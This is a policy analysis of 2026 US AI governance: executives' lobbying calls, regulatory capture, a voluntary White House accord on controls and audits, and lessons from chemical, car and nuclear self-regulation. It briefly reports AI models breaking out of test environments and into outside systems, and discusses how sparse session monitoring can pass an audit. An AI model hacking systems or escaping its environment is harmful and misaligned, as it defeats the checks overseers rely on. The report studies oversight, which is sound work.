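An executive's call can also lead to stricter treatment. According to *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), a phone call from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, apparently helped trigger the June export order against Anthropic's models. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so this was not an ordinary case of a company trying to hurt a competitor. The public does not know what Jassy asked for.

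When executives are divided, it can matter a lot whom the president hears last. In May, Anthropic and OpenAI had given their support through the normal process, and Sacks undid it within hours. Some senior officials were frustrated that one private conversation could divert a plan they had prepared carefully, 张 reports. But regular access probably matters more than a well-timed call. Being last helped Sacks for less than two weeks, while the regulator's opponents had several conversations with Trump over a longer period. By the time of the September lunch, The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) described Huang and Sacks as Trump's advisers on the subject.

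### Is this regulatory capture?

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler's classic account of regulatory capture, argues that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can do things for companies that they cannot do themselves, above all keep out new competitors. Each company gains a great deal from this and so has good reason to organise and offer politicians money and votes, while customers each lose a little and rarely find out. One of Stigler's examples was the board that regulated American airlines, which had not allowed any new major carriers since 1938.

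Under Stigler's theory, companies that ask for rules deserve the most scrutiny. The three executives made essentially this argument against the FINRA-style body. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sacks made it again in response to Amodei's November plan, which he called "regulatory capture". A body that depends on its members for money and expertise could write tests that suit the leading developers and burden newer ones. The theory fits the May order less well, because the order imposed no duties and the models most likely to qualify for review were those of the companies that supported it.

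Researchers who have studied AI policy worry more about the opposite problem, industry capture. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts were mainly concerned that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen thought companies gained influence by setting the agenda, and thirteen mentioned direct advocacy. On this view, the calls from Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang are the more worrying ones.

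Nearly every executive's argument suited their own company, so their commercial interests don't show which side is right. Meta planned to invest between $130 billion and $145 billion in 2026, mostly in AI, and Nvidia had $279 billion in supply obligations. Duprey notes that anything that slows model deployment would directly hurt those investments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might have found it easy to meet standards they had helped to write.

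Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). To show capture, a critic must explain what policy would have served the public, show that the actual policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry meant to cause that shift. The shorter review window in the June order meets only part of this test. Some companies wanted a shorter window, and a longer one would have given testers more time. But nobody has shown that the companies' pressure produced the cut, and more companies may agree to a 30-day review than to a 90-day one.

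The industry's intention is clearer in the case of the abandoned regulator, but the public interest is harder to identify. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, 79% favoured government testing of models before release and 87% wanted the government to be able to block dangerous ones. But these voters were answering a question about the government, and the proposed body would have depended on the industry. The plan was never detailed enough to show whether the three executives, by stopping it, prevented useful tests or a regulator that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have captured.

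### What the president learned from the calls

Officials' need for companies' knowledge is real, but it is a weak defence of these particular calls. Officials cannot set a sensible review period, for instance, without knowing how quickly a company's models become outdated or how long a useful test takes.

Sacks reportedly warned Trump about delays and about what future administrations might do, neither of which required inside knowledge of AI models. If Musk never saw the order, as he said, he could not have given Trump expert advice on its contents. Huang, Musk and Zuckerberg knew more about the industry that the FINRA-style body would have regulated, but their main reported argument was about which companies would gain power from it.

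Zuckerberg's warning about a one-month delay comes closest to the kind of knowledge officials need. It has some basis, since UK AISI puts the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, only months behind the closed ones. But a company can keep working on its next model while a finished one is reviewed before release. The delay costs the company revenue and holds up its customers, though its researchers can keep their lead. A president who heard the warning by phone, with no technical staff on the line, could easily have missed the difference between delaying a release and delaying research.

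The companies had a better opportunity to share what they knew in the weeks before 20 May, when officials briefed them on the draft and some companies argued for a shorter review. That process was also private and open mainly to large companies. But it involved people who could question a technical claim, and nearly all of the draft they saw remained after the calls.

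## What has come of the September 2026 White House accord?

The Trump administration considered an AI regulator over the summer but ended up with a voluntary accord. Mark Zuckerberg, who had reportedly lobbied against the regulator, wrote the draft. Six companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026, committing to check their own safety controls and to let an outside auditor check them as well. So far the accord has led to a task force and, on 3 December, a set of dates for the first steps. The earliest deadline, 31 December, has not yet passed, so it is too early to judge whether the companies have met their commitments.

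### Zuckerberg's draft

In the week before the signing, Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for President Xi Jinping of China. The idea for the accord came from their conversation, according to *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026), a summary of reports by Semafor and Politico. Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang of Nvidia about principles for the executives' next meeting with Trump, and circulated a draft before the lunch. Huang helped gather support among the guests. Politico's sources described Zuckerberg as the accord's chief architect, though two of them said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

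The officials' changes would be the best evidence of government influence on the accord, but outsiders can't identify them without seeing the drafts. In 2023 the White House asked companies for commitments, whereas this time an executive wrote the commitments and brought them to the White House. A company that drafts its own commitments has little reason to include any it would find hard to keep.

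Companies often accept voluntary measures to head off a law. Trump weakened that motive on the day of the lunch. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he promised the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails". The executives still had reasons to sign. AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, and some of the guests had called for a slowdown. Trump said the executives had also agreed to win over communities that oppose data centres, for example by giving money to local schools.

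Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but neither company signed. Both companies develop their own models and had signed the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024, so the accord covers less of the industry than the earlier promises did. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was something "the whole industry could come to".

### Seven signatures

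Reports differ on the document's title and on how strongly its measures are worded. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026), an article from the Indian news agency ANI, gives the title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and presents the measures as requirements. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the document that Trump posted on his social media platform that evening is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and under it companies "should" take the measures. It is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

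The accord's title follows the wording of an executive order of the same day, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The accord therefore concerns AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*, a newsletter of the non-profit Center for AI Safety.

Trump signed the accord along with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Brockman is OpenAI's president, and the other five are chief executives (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Later White House statements list SpaceX instead of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The text assigns duties only to companies, so it is unclear what Trump's signature commits him to.

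### The four layers

The accord describes four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, in areas such as hacking, biology and chemical threats. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
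3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they found.

Large banks manage risk in a similar way. Engineers with a product due to launch may not want to discover that the monitoring system they built misses problems. The second team has less reason to ignore those failures, and the auditor has even less. Because both report to the board committee, a chief executive can't easily hide a bad result from the directors.

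The phrase "as intended" is the weak point, because the company decides what its controls are intended to do. Suppose a company's software reviews one in every hundred sessions in which AI agents work on its internal systems, because reviewing more would be expensive. An auditor who confirms this rate can truthfully report that the control operates as intended. The accord does not require the auditor to judge whether the rate is high enough.

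The line about hacking is more demanding because it covers what models do as well as how the company organises its checks. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed tests in which models got into outside systems or beyond their test environments. Deutscher reports that leading developers already had controls against this, but the controls did not always work, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Under a literal reading of the accord, any new break-in by a signatory's model would mean the company had failed to do what it should, and outsiders might learn of the break-in from the victim.

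The measures are worded as things that companies "should" do, but the text ends with a stronger statement that each signatory is "committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. In the passage webindia123 quoted, the signatories also acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

But the accord has no penalty, names nobody to enforce it, and does not require companies to publish their audits. Unlike the Seoul commitments, it includes no promise to hold back a model whose risks the company cannot control. If an auditor finds a serious flaw the week before a launch, the company should fix it, but nothing in the four layers requires the company to delay the launch.

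*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump expected the companies to police one another. Rivals would be motivated to inspect each other, but the accord gives no company the right to do so. The signatories agreed only to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

### The bill that failed the same day

On the day of the lunch, Senate opponents blocked a bill that would have required developers to give the government access to their models 45 days before release. The timing does not show that the accord contributed to the bill's failure.

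The bill would have let government testers examine a model even if the company objected, whereas no government body examines anything under the accord. Forty-five days would also have been much longer than outside testers had with GPT-5, though perhaps still too short to find dangers that emerge slowly.

The accord has one advantage over a rule about access before release, because its controls should also apply during training and after deployment. In several 2026 incidents, models that companies were still testing broke into real systems, so government access in the last 45 days before launch might have come too late to prevent the break-ins. A law could combine compulsory access with continuous internal controls, so the two proposals conflict only if politicians treat the accord as a reason not to legislate.

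### The task force

At the lunch, Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would consult the industry and then name someone to oversee the agreement. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon under-secretary Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist.

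The task force's members include Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) adds the defense secretary and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Bessent had argued for stronger oversight of AI that year, and Sacks had helped to delay the May order, so the task force includes people from different sides of the earlier disagreement.

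The task force's main product will be a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for, due within 120 days. According to *Trump's AI task force starts work* (Stan, 2026), the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started the 120 days. The report is therefore due by 12 February 2027, shortly after the last deadline the companies have agreed to, so the public could learn from it which companies met their deadlines.

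Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. The group issued the October instruction to report incidents and has commissioned a second report, on AI risk, from the president's science advisers. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Zuckerberg and Huang both sit on the president's science council, so if the council writes the report, two signatories will advise the officials who follow up on promises the two men made.

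The task force has no legal power to enforce the accord, though Ferguson's FTC could act against a company that misled customers about its audits.

### The dates of 3 December

The original accord had no timetable. On 3 December, officials from the task force met representatives of all six companies, and the White House published a set of dates that evening. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists five promises, all still voluntary.

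By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The last promise is softer, since each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review its compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

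These dates are an improvement on the White House commitments of 2023, which had none. A deadline also seems to have worked after the Seoul summit, but companies there had promised to publish safety frameworks, and anyone could see whether they had. Most of the new promises concern events inside a company, so outsiders may find very little evidence of whether it met each deadline.

| Promise | What an outsider could check the next day | What would probably stay hidden |
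|---|---|---|
| Internal team, 31 December | Whether the company has announced a team and who leads it | Its size and budget, and whether it is an existing team with a new name |
| External auditor, 31 December | The auditor's name, if the company or the auditor discloses it | The fee, the models covered, the auditor's access and the date of any report |
| Roadmap for controls, 31 December | Whether the company has announced one, and whether it contains dates | Whether engineers think it is feasible, and what they left out |
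| Minimum standards, 31 January | Only what the company chooses to publish | The standards themselves, and whether current models meet them |
| Board committee meeting, 31 January (an aim) | Whether the company has disclosed such a committee and its members | Whether it met, what it read and what it decided |

Suppose a signatory issues a press release on 31 December saying that it has formed a "model assurance team", engaged a well-known audit firm and put a two-page roadmap on its website. A journalist could reasonably report the next day that the company had met all three of the first deadlines. But the journalist could not tell from the release whether the team consists of forty new specialists or four existing employees with new job titles, or whether the auditor may examine models that the company uses only internally, where some of the worst failures of 2026 began.

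A second company might publish a roadmap but say nothing about an auditor. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it had hired one under a confidential contract or hired nobody. Wang and colleagues had this problem when they scored the 2023 commitments, and a journalist on deadline has fewer ways to find out. The roadmap is the only one of the five commitments that a company can't keep privately, because it is a promise to announce something.

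The journalist would learn even less on 1 February. Each company can set its own minimum standards, so it could simply write down what it already does. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia are publicly traded and generally disclose who sits on their board committees, but a list of members does not show that a committee discussed the accord. If a company's committee has not met, the company can still say that it aimed to hold a meeting.

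A short notice from each company would fix much of this. It could name the auditor, the models covered, the kind of access and the date of the first report, without describing any security weakness. The White House could also publish the notices together, which would make a missing one easy to spot.

### Who pays the auditor, and what may the auditor see?

The companies hire the auditors and so presumably pay them. An auditor who reports that a client's controls are inadequate may not get the next contract, and one who hopes to sell the client other services has another reason to be lenient.

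Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to limit it. Under the act, independent directors of a listed company choose the auditor and set its pay. The auditor may not sell the client certain other services, and a public board inspects the audit firms. Clayton knows this system well from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees it, in Trump's first term.

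The accord borrows part of this structure. Its auditors report to an independent board committee, so someone other than the managers whose work they criticise hears their findings. But the accord does not require the committee to choose the auditors, restrict their other business with the company, or provide for anyone to inspect them. It also does not define "independent". At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so even directors who are formally independent owe him their seats.

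The accord also leaves open what an auditor may see, which could matter more than who pays. An auditor might only read the company's policies, or might also interview staff and examine logs of what models did. The most thorough audit would try to defeat the controls, for example by having a model attempt a forbidden action and checking whether anyone noticed. Any of the three could count as an independent assessment under the accord.

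In August, an auditor who only read policies could have confirmed that Anthropic had a monitoring process, but one with access to the logs might have found the false murder tip that the company did not notice until late September.

Even Anthropic, which is unusually willing to publish criticism of itself, limited what METR could see or publish in its reviews. The accord does not require the other signatories to allow even this limited review.

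Auditors also need a standard to audit against. Deutscher reports that the startup AIUC released a framework for AI safety audits in 2025, developed with input from several AI companies and more than 250 executives of large firms. The six signatories plan to work out their own standards at their regular meetings. They know the technology better than any outsider, but they are unlikely to choose a standard that several of them would fail.

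The December dates also mean that the board committees could meet before the auditors report because, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline. A company that hires its auditor on 31 December gives the auditor only a month before the committee is due to meet. Zuckerberg had said that the boards would "independently review the reports that come from the auditors", but there may be no report by the first meeting. The directors would then have to judge compliance on the word of the staff whose work the auditor is supposed to check.

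### Which companies would have done this anyway?

Some signatories already had parts of the four layers. OpenAI set up an independent board committee on safety in September 2024. Months before the lunch, Anthropic had let METR publish a critical review of an Anthropic risk report. If either company announces a board committee or an outside evaluator in December, the announcement will be weak evidence that the accord changed anything.

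OpenAI also showed that it could hold back without the accord. The day before the lunch, it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to Rugaber and colleagues. On the day of the signing, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on television that the company's caution included "sometimes not training a model", a larger concession than anything in the four layers.

What Meta, xAI and Nvidia do will be better evidence of the accord's effect. All three scored well below Anthropic and OpenAI in SaferAI's assessment of safety frameworks, and xAI had weakened its promise on outside testing. If xAI names an auditor by 31 December and gives it access to unreleased models, the accord will probably have had some effect. But Illinois has passed a law requiring a yearly independent audit, so a company might already have been looking for an auditor.

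Microsoft and Amazon could be roughly compared with the signatories, since they heard the same arguments at the lunch but did not sign. If they hire safety auditors at about the same time as the signatories, the cause is more likely to be state law or customer pressure than the accord. Two companies are not enough to establish whether the accord had an effect, but few voluntary commitments in AI have allowed a comparison of this kind.

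### A start or a substitute?

The accord's defenders present it as a first step. "This is a start," Zuckerberg said outside the White House. Johnson called it a set of voluntary commitments that "sets forth expectations", and said people need to provide oversight and transparency. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance, at an event the same day, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

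Speed is a fair point in the accord's favour. About a week passed between the dinner and the signatures, and the companies had agreed to dates within ten weeks, whereas a federal rule typically takes years. Text that six competitors have accepted could also give Congress a starting point for a law, just as California turned the companies' voluntary safety frameworks into a legal duty. Because the accord concerns how a company organises its checks, it should go out of date more slowly than a rule that defines dangerous models by their computing power.

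Critics doubt that the accord binds anyone, although Trump called it "almost like a constitution" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). Newsweek's commentary, as summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), objected that morality is perhaps the last word one might associate with American boardrooms. This argument is weak because companies also keep promises to protect their reputations or to stay on good terms with the government. A better objection is that people mostly can't find out who has broken a promise under the accord, so reputation gives companies little reason to comply.

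Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On this view, the accord let Trump answer public fear without restricting the industry. The day's events support this fairly well, since he refused guardrails and praised the executives' "tremendous self-policing" within hours. Amodei was more guarded. Although he had just signed a document on the subject, he said that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

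The follow-up has been more serious than the critics had reason to expect. Officials formed a working group, called the companies back and got dates from them. The December meeting also dealt with cryptography, and both sides repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Regular meetings let officials make requests unrelated to the four layers, and that opportunity may prove more useful than the layers themselves.

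The weakest part of the defenders' case is the claim that a law may follow. The accord sets no date or condition for writing its measures into law, and the task force discussed no new laws at its first meeting. To write an audit law, members of Congress would need to know what the auditors found, which controls failed and how much access the auditors needed, but the companies can keep all of that private.

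## Have voluntary agreements been kept in other industries?

It will take years to find out whether the September accord makes frontier AI safer. Companies in other industries made comparable promises decades ago, and researchers have found mostly poor results. American chemical companies that joined a safety programme did not cut their pollution faster than companies that stayed out, and European carmakers missed their own target for carbon dioxide. A federal programme on toxic chemicals reached its goal, but economists still disagree about whether the programme was the reason. The best results came from American nuclear power stations after the industry created its own inspectorate, backed by a strong regulator and an insurer.

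In the two chemical cases, researchers could compare companies that made the promise with companies that did not. Nearly every large carmaker and every nuclear utility took part, so in those cases researchers can compare results only with a target or with earlier years.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careless firms damaged the reputation of careful ones. In 1989 the industry's American trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

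*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that members promised to follow ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but not to achieve any particular results. The code on pollution called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without stating how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment that no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to meet the codes.

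To test whether the programme worked, King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of the emissions that American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Their sample covered 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Then they compared each facility's emissions with the level they would expect for its size and type.

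Companies that joined were already dirtier than their competitors. In one statistical model, they also improved more slowly than non-members. In another, which compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, membership made no significant difference. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. The association could therefore have pointed to a large improvement among its members, and only the comparison with non-members shows that the programme probably did not cause it.

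This comparison is weak because companies choose whether to join. If those that join find pollution hardest to cut, the programme will look worse than it is. In the working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also criticised some of King and Lenox's data, because factories reported changes in their output so inconsistently that a plant whose production had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

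They solved this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant under study. For example, if political pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership then costs Dow less, so it is more likely to join. If it does, its Louisiana plant belongs to a member for a reason unrelated to Louisiana. A comparison based on such cases is fairer, provided the New Jersey clean-up doesn't also make it cheaper to cut pollution in Louisiana.

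The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Plants owned by members emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so membership offset more than three years of those cuts. The size of the effect is uncertain because the working paper, which used a smaller sample, found increases of 7% to 9%, and only in some of its calculations. But neither version found that members cut pollution more than non-members on average.

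*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three problems that could explain why a safety programme would make pollution worse. Companies can free-ride, enjoying the industry's better reputation while others do the work. Bad performers have the most to gain from joining (adverse selection). Once a company has joined, it can reduce its efforts if nobody checks (moral hazard). King and Lenox add that a shared label can act as a smoke screen, because it makes good and bad companies look alike to the public.

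The programme may have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership reduced accidents. One plausible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. If so, companies are more likely to keep a vague promise when doing so also protects them.

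The pollution studies also end before the industry tightened the rules. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that every member has needed certification by an independent third party since 2005. King wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in improving the programme. Outsiders had been able to use public data to show that the first version was not working.

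### The 33/50 programme on toxic chemicals

In 1991 the EPA began writing to chief executives to ask for help in cutting national releases and transfers of 17 dangerous chemicals. The 33/50 programme was named after its goals, a 33% cut by 1992 and a 50% cut by 1995. Of the four cases, this is the closest to a request to an AI executive, because the letters went to people who could decide and a refusal carried no penalty. About 1,300 companies agreed (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011, *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*). They did not have to promise a specific reduction and could drop out at will. Those that joined got publicity, a certificate and the chance to learn about other companies' methods.

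By the EPA's account, the country reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early. But the agency measured the cuts from 1988, three years before it sent the first letters. Congress's audit office concluded that most of the reduction could not readily be attributed to the programme, because much of it happened before the programme began or came from companies that never joined (GAO, 1994).

Economists then compared participants with non-participants, and their results conflict. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton, 2016) summarises a 1999 study by Khanna and Damon, which found that participants cut their emissions more than non-participants did but fell short of the programme's goals. Innes and Sam (2008) also found that the programme reduced pollution. They argue that companies joined because they expected less attention from regulators, and got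 it. That would have given participants a stronger incentive than a certificate.

Later studies found less evidence that participation reduced releases. A 2006 study by Gamper-Rabindran, also summarised by Griffiths and colleagues, found that it did not lower them in most industries. Vidovic and Khanna studied 2,034 facilities owned by 197 participating companies. Only some of these facilities had made their own commitment to the EPA. Releases fell over the life of the programme, but a facility's own commitment had no measurable effect on them.

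That comparison could miss a real effect. If a chief executive joined the program and ordered every plant to cut its emissions, the plants that had written to the EPA and those that had not would both cut emissions, and Vidovic and Khanna would find no difference. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (a different Khanna), also used data on individual facilities but found that participants cut releases significantly faster than non-participants. Two decades of research have not settled the dispute, even though companies had to report these emissions by law.

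An Ohio programme suggests that being invited to make a voluntary commitment may matter more than making one. In 2007 the state's environmental agency invited 100 of its largest polluters to set their own five-year goals, and 44 of them joined, along with nine other facilities. Griffiths and colleagues found that an invitation led to a significant fall in air emissions whether or not the facility joined. Companies may have read the invitation as a warning that the state was watching them. Alternatively, some facilities may have been invited because of an unusually bad year and would have improved anyway, although the researchers tried to allow for such differences by comparing similar facilities.

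Improvements can also fade. Griffiths and colleagues cite a study of Climate Wise, another federal programme, in which participants did better than others at first but lost the advantage within one or two years, so anyone evaluating the programme early would have judged it a success.

### European cars

In March 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of its members' new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. That was 25% below the 1995 level of 186 grams, according to DieselNet's *EU*. Japanese and Korean makers made matching promises for 2009. The European Commission had wanted such commitments as part of its climate strategy and warned that it would propose a law if the carmakers failed.

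This promise was far better designed than Responsible Care. It had a numerical target and a deadline, and national governments collected data on the cars sold each year. ACEA's members met the intermediate target of 165 to 170 grams for 2003, with an average of 163.7. Then progress nearly stopped, and the average fell by less than three grams over the next three years.

By 2008 it was 153.3 grams, or about one gram less after adjusting for a change in the test procedure, according to the European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010). The carmakers had delivered roughly 70% of the reduction they had promised. This overstates the effect of the promise, because some of the reduction came from customers switching to diesel cars, which emit less carbon dioxide per kilometre than petrol ones. On the Commission's figures, the switch explains about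 3 of the 19 grams by which average emissions from all makers' new cars fell between 2000 and 2008.

Two things help explain the failure. Carmakers were selling heavier and more powerful cars, which tend to use more fuel, and a company that gave up those sales would have lost money to its competitors. The target also applied to the association as a whole, so the association could miss it even if one maker cut its emissions sharply, and the agreement named no company as responsible.

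By 2006 it was clear that the carmakers would miss the target. According to *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), a report by the campaign group Transport & Environment, this failure inspired legally binding limits. The Commission proposed them in 2007, and the European Union (2009) adopted them in April 2009. The European Parliament's *Emission performance standards for new passenger cars* (2009) gives the new limit as an average of 130 grams by 2012, though lawmakers phased it in until 2015. Each manufacturer now had its own target and paid a penalty for every gram above it.

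Emissions began to fall faster before the law took effect. ACEA's average dropped by nearly five grams in 2008, compared with less than two grams a year over the previous seven years. Transport & Environment attributes the fuel-saving models that carmakers introduced that year partly to the coming law, but also to record oil prices and new taxes on high-emission cars. The average for all new cars fell below 130 grams in 2013. The binding target gave carmakers a stronger reason to cut emissions, but also to exploit the official tests. The gap between test results and real driving widened over the same years, so part of the reduction appeared only in the laboratory.

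### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to stricter government rules. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined.

INPO is much more demanding than Responsible Care was. About every two years, a team of around 20 people, many of them on loan from other utilities, inspects each site. The whole process takes five to six weeks, and each site gets a grade from one to five. At a yearly meeting, INPO's president reads the grades aloud to the chief executives of all the utilities, and those with poor results have to explain themselves to their peers.

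The grades are not public, but the industry's insurer is allowed to see them and charges lower premiums for well-rated sites. A utility that left INPO would probably lose its insurance. INPO also warns the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about serious problems at a plant, and the NRC can shut the plant down.

These pressures combined at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems, including staff asleep at work, and the owner did too little about them. The NRC eventually closed the plant. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO then criticised the owner's plan for reopening it so severely that several top executives lost their jobs.

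Safety figures improved. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that there were about 530 unplanned reactor shutdowns in 1985 and that the number had fallen nearly tenfold by 2007. Workers' exposure to radiation fell to about a sixth of its 1985 level. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, also found that the risk of unplanned outages fell after the accident. These outages matter for safety because most begin with an emergency shutdown, which puts great stress on a plant's equipment.

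*Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's book and the main study of INPO, gives self-regulation much of the credit and treats it as a surprising success. The title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any one plant could end the whole industry, which gave each of them a reason to care how the others ran their reactors.

But the figures don't establish that INPO itself caused the improvement. Every utility belonged to it, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the government tightened its own rules at the same time. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as the start of a sudden and permanent increase in the intensity of NRC regulation. At most, the figures show that self-policing and strict regulation worked well together.

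INPO's visits did not always prevent serious damage. In 2002 workers discovered a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Until then, NRC inspectors had given the plant their best rating for every aspect of its performance, as a member noted at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives.

In 2010 the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill was considering a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, William Reilly, said that such a body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

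James Ellis, a retired admiral who had run INPO, explains in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015) why the model is hard to copy. He points to a single accident that changed the whole industry, regional utilities that competed little with one another, nearly identical technology, and no trade secrets to protect. A utility therefore lost nothing by teaching one in another region how to run a reactor more safely.

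### Why some promises were kept

The four cases differ on five conditions that could plausibly affect whether companies keep a promise.

| | Responsible Care, before 2002 | 33/50 | European cars | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable target | No | For the country, not for each company | For the association, not for each company | A grade for each site |
| Outside measurement | Of emissions, not of compliance with the codes | Emissions reported by law | Data from national governments | Inspections by INPO and the NRC |
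| Few firms with a shared fate | Shared reputation, but 130 to 160 members | No, about 1,300 companies | Few firms, but strong competition | 26 utilities with little competition |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, never used | None | None | Higher premiums, loss of insurance, referral to the NRC |
| Credible threat of law | Only a general fear of regulation | For some of the chemicals | Stated in 1998, credible from about 2007 | Strict law already in force |
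| Result | No extra cut in pollution | Goal reached, cause disputed | About 70% of the promised cut | Large improvement, cause hard to isolate |

The carmakers missed their target even though it was measurable and there was good outside data, so a measurable target was clearly not enough. But the data made the failure impossible to deny and gave lawmakers a number to write into the regulation. If the promise had been as vague as the pollution code in Responsible Care, lawmakers would have had no agreed failure to respond to.

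Sanctions and the threat of law seem to have made the larger difference. King and Lenox suspect that an industry needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", meaning people independent of the companies who know enough to judge them. INPO's inspectors were well informed but not fully independent, and the penalties came from the NRC and the insurer. King's article for Tuck lists impartial evaluation and pressure from government or campaign groups among the features of programmes that work. These conclusions rest on few cases, and the only case that met all five conditions followed a frightening accident, which might have changed the utilities' behaviour under almost any arrangement.

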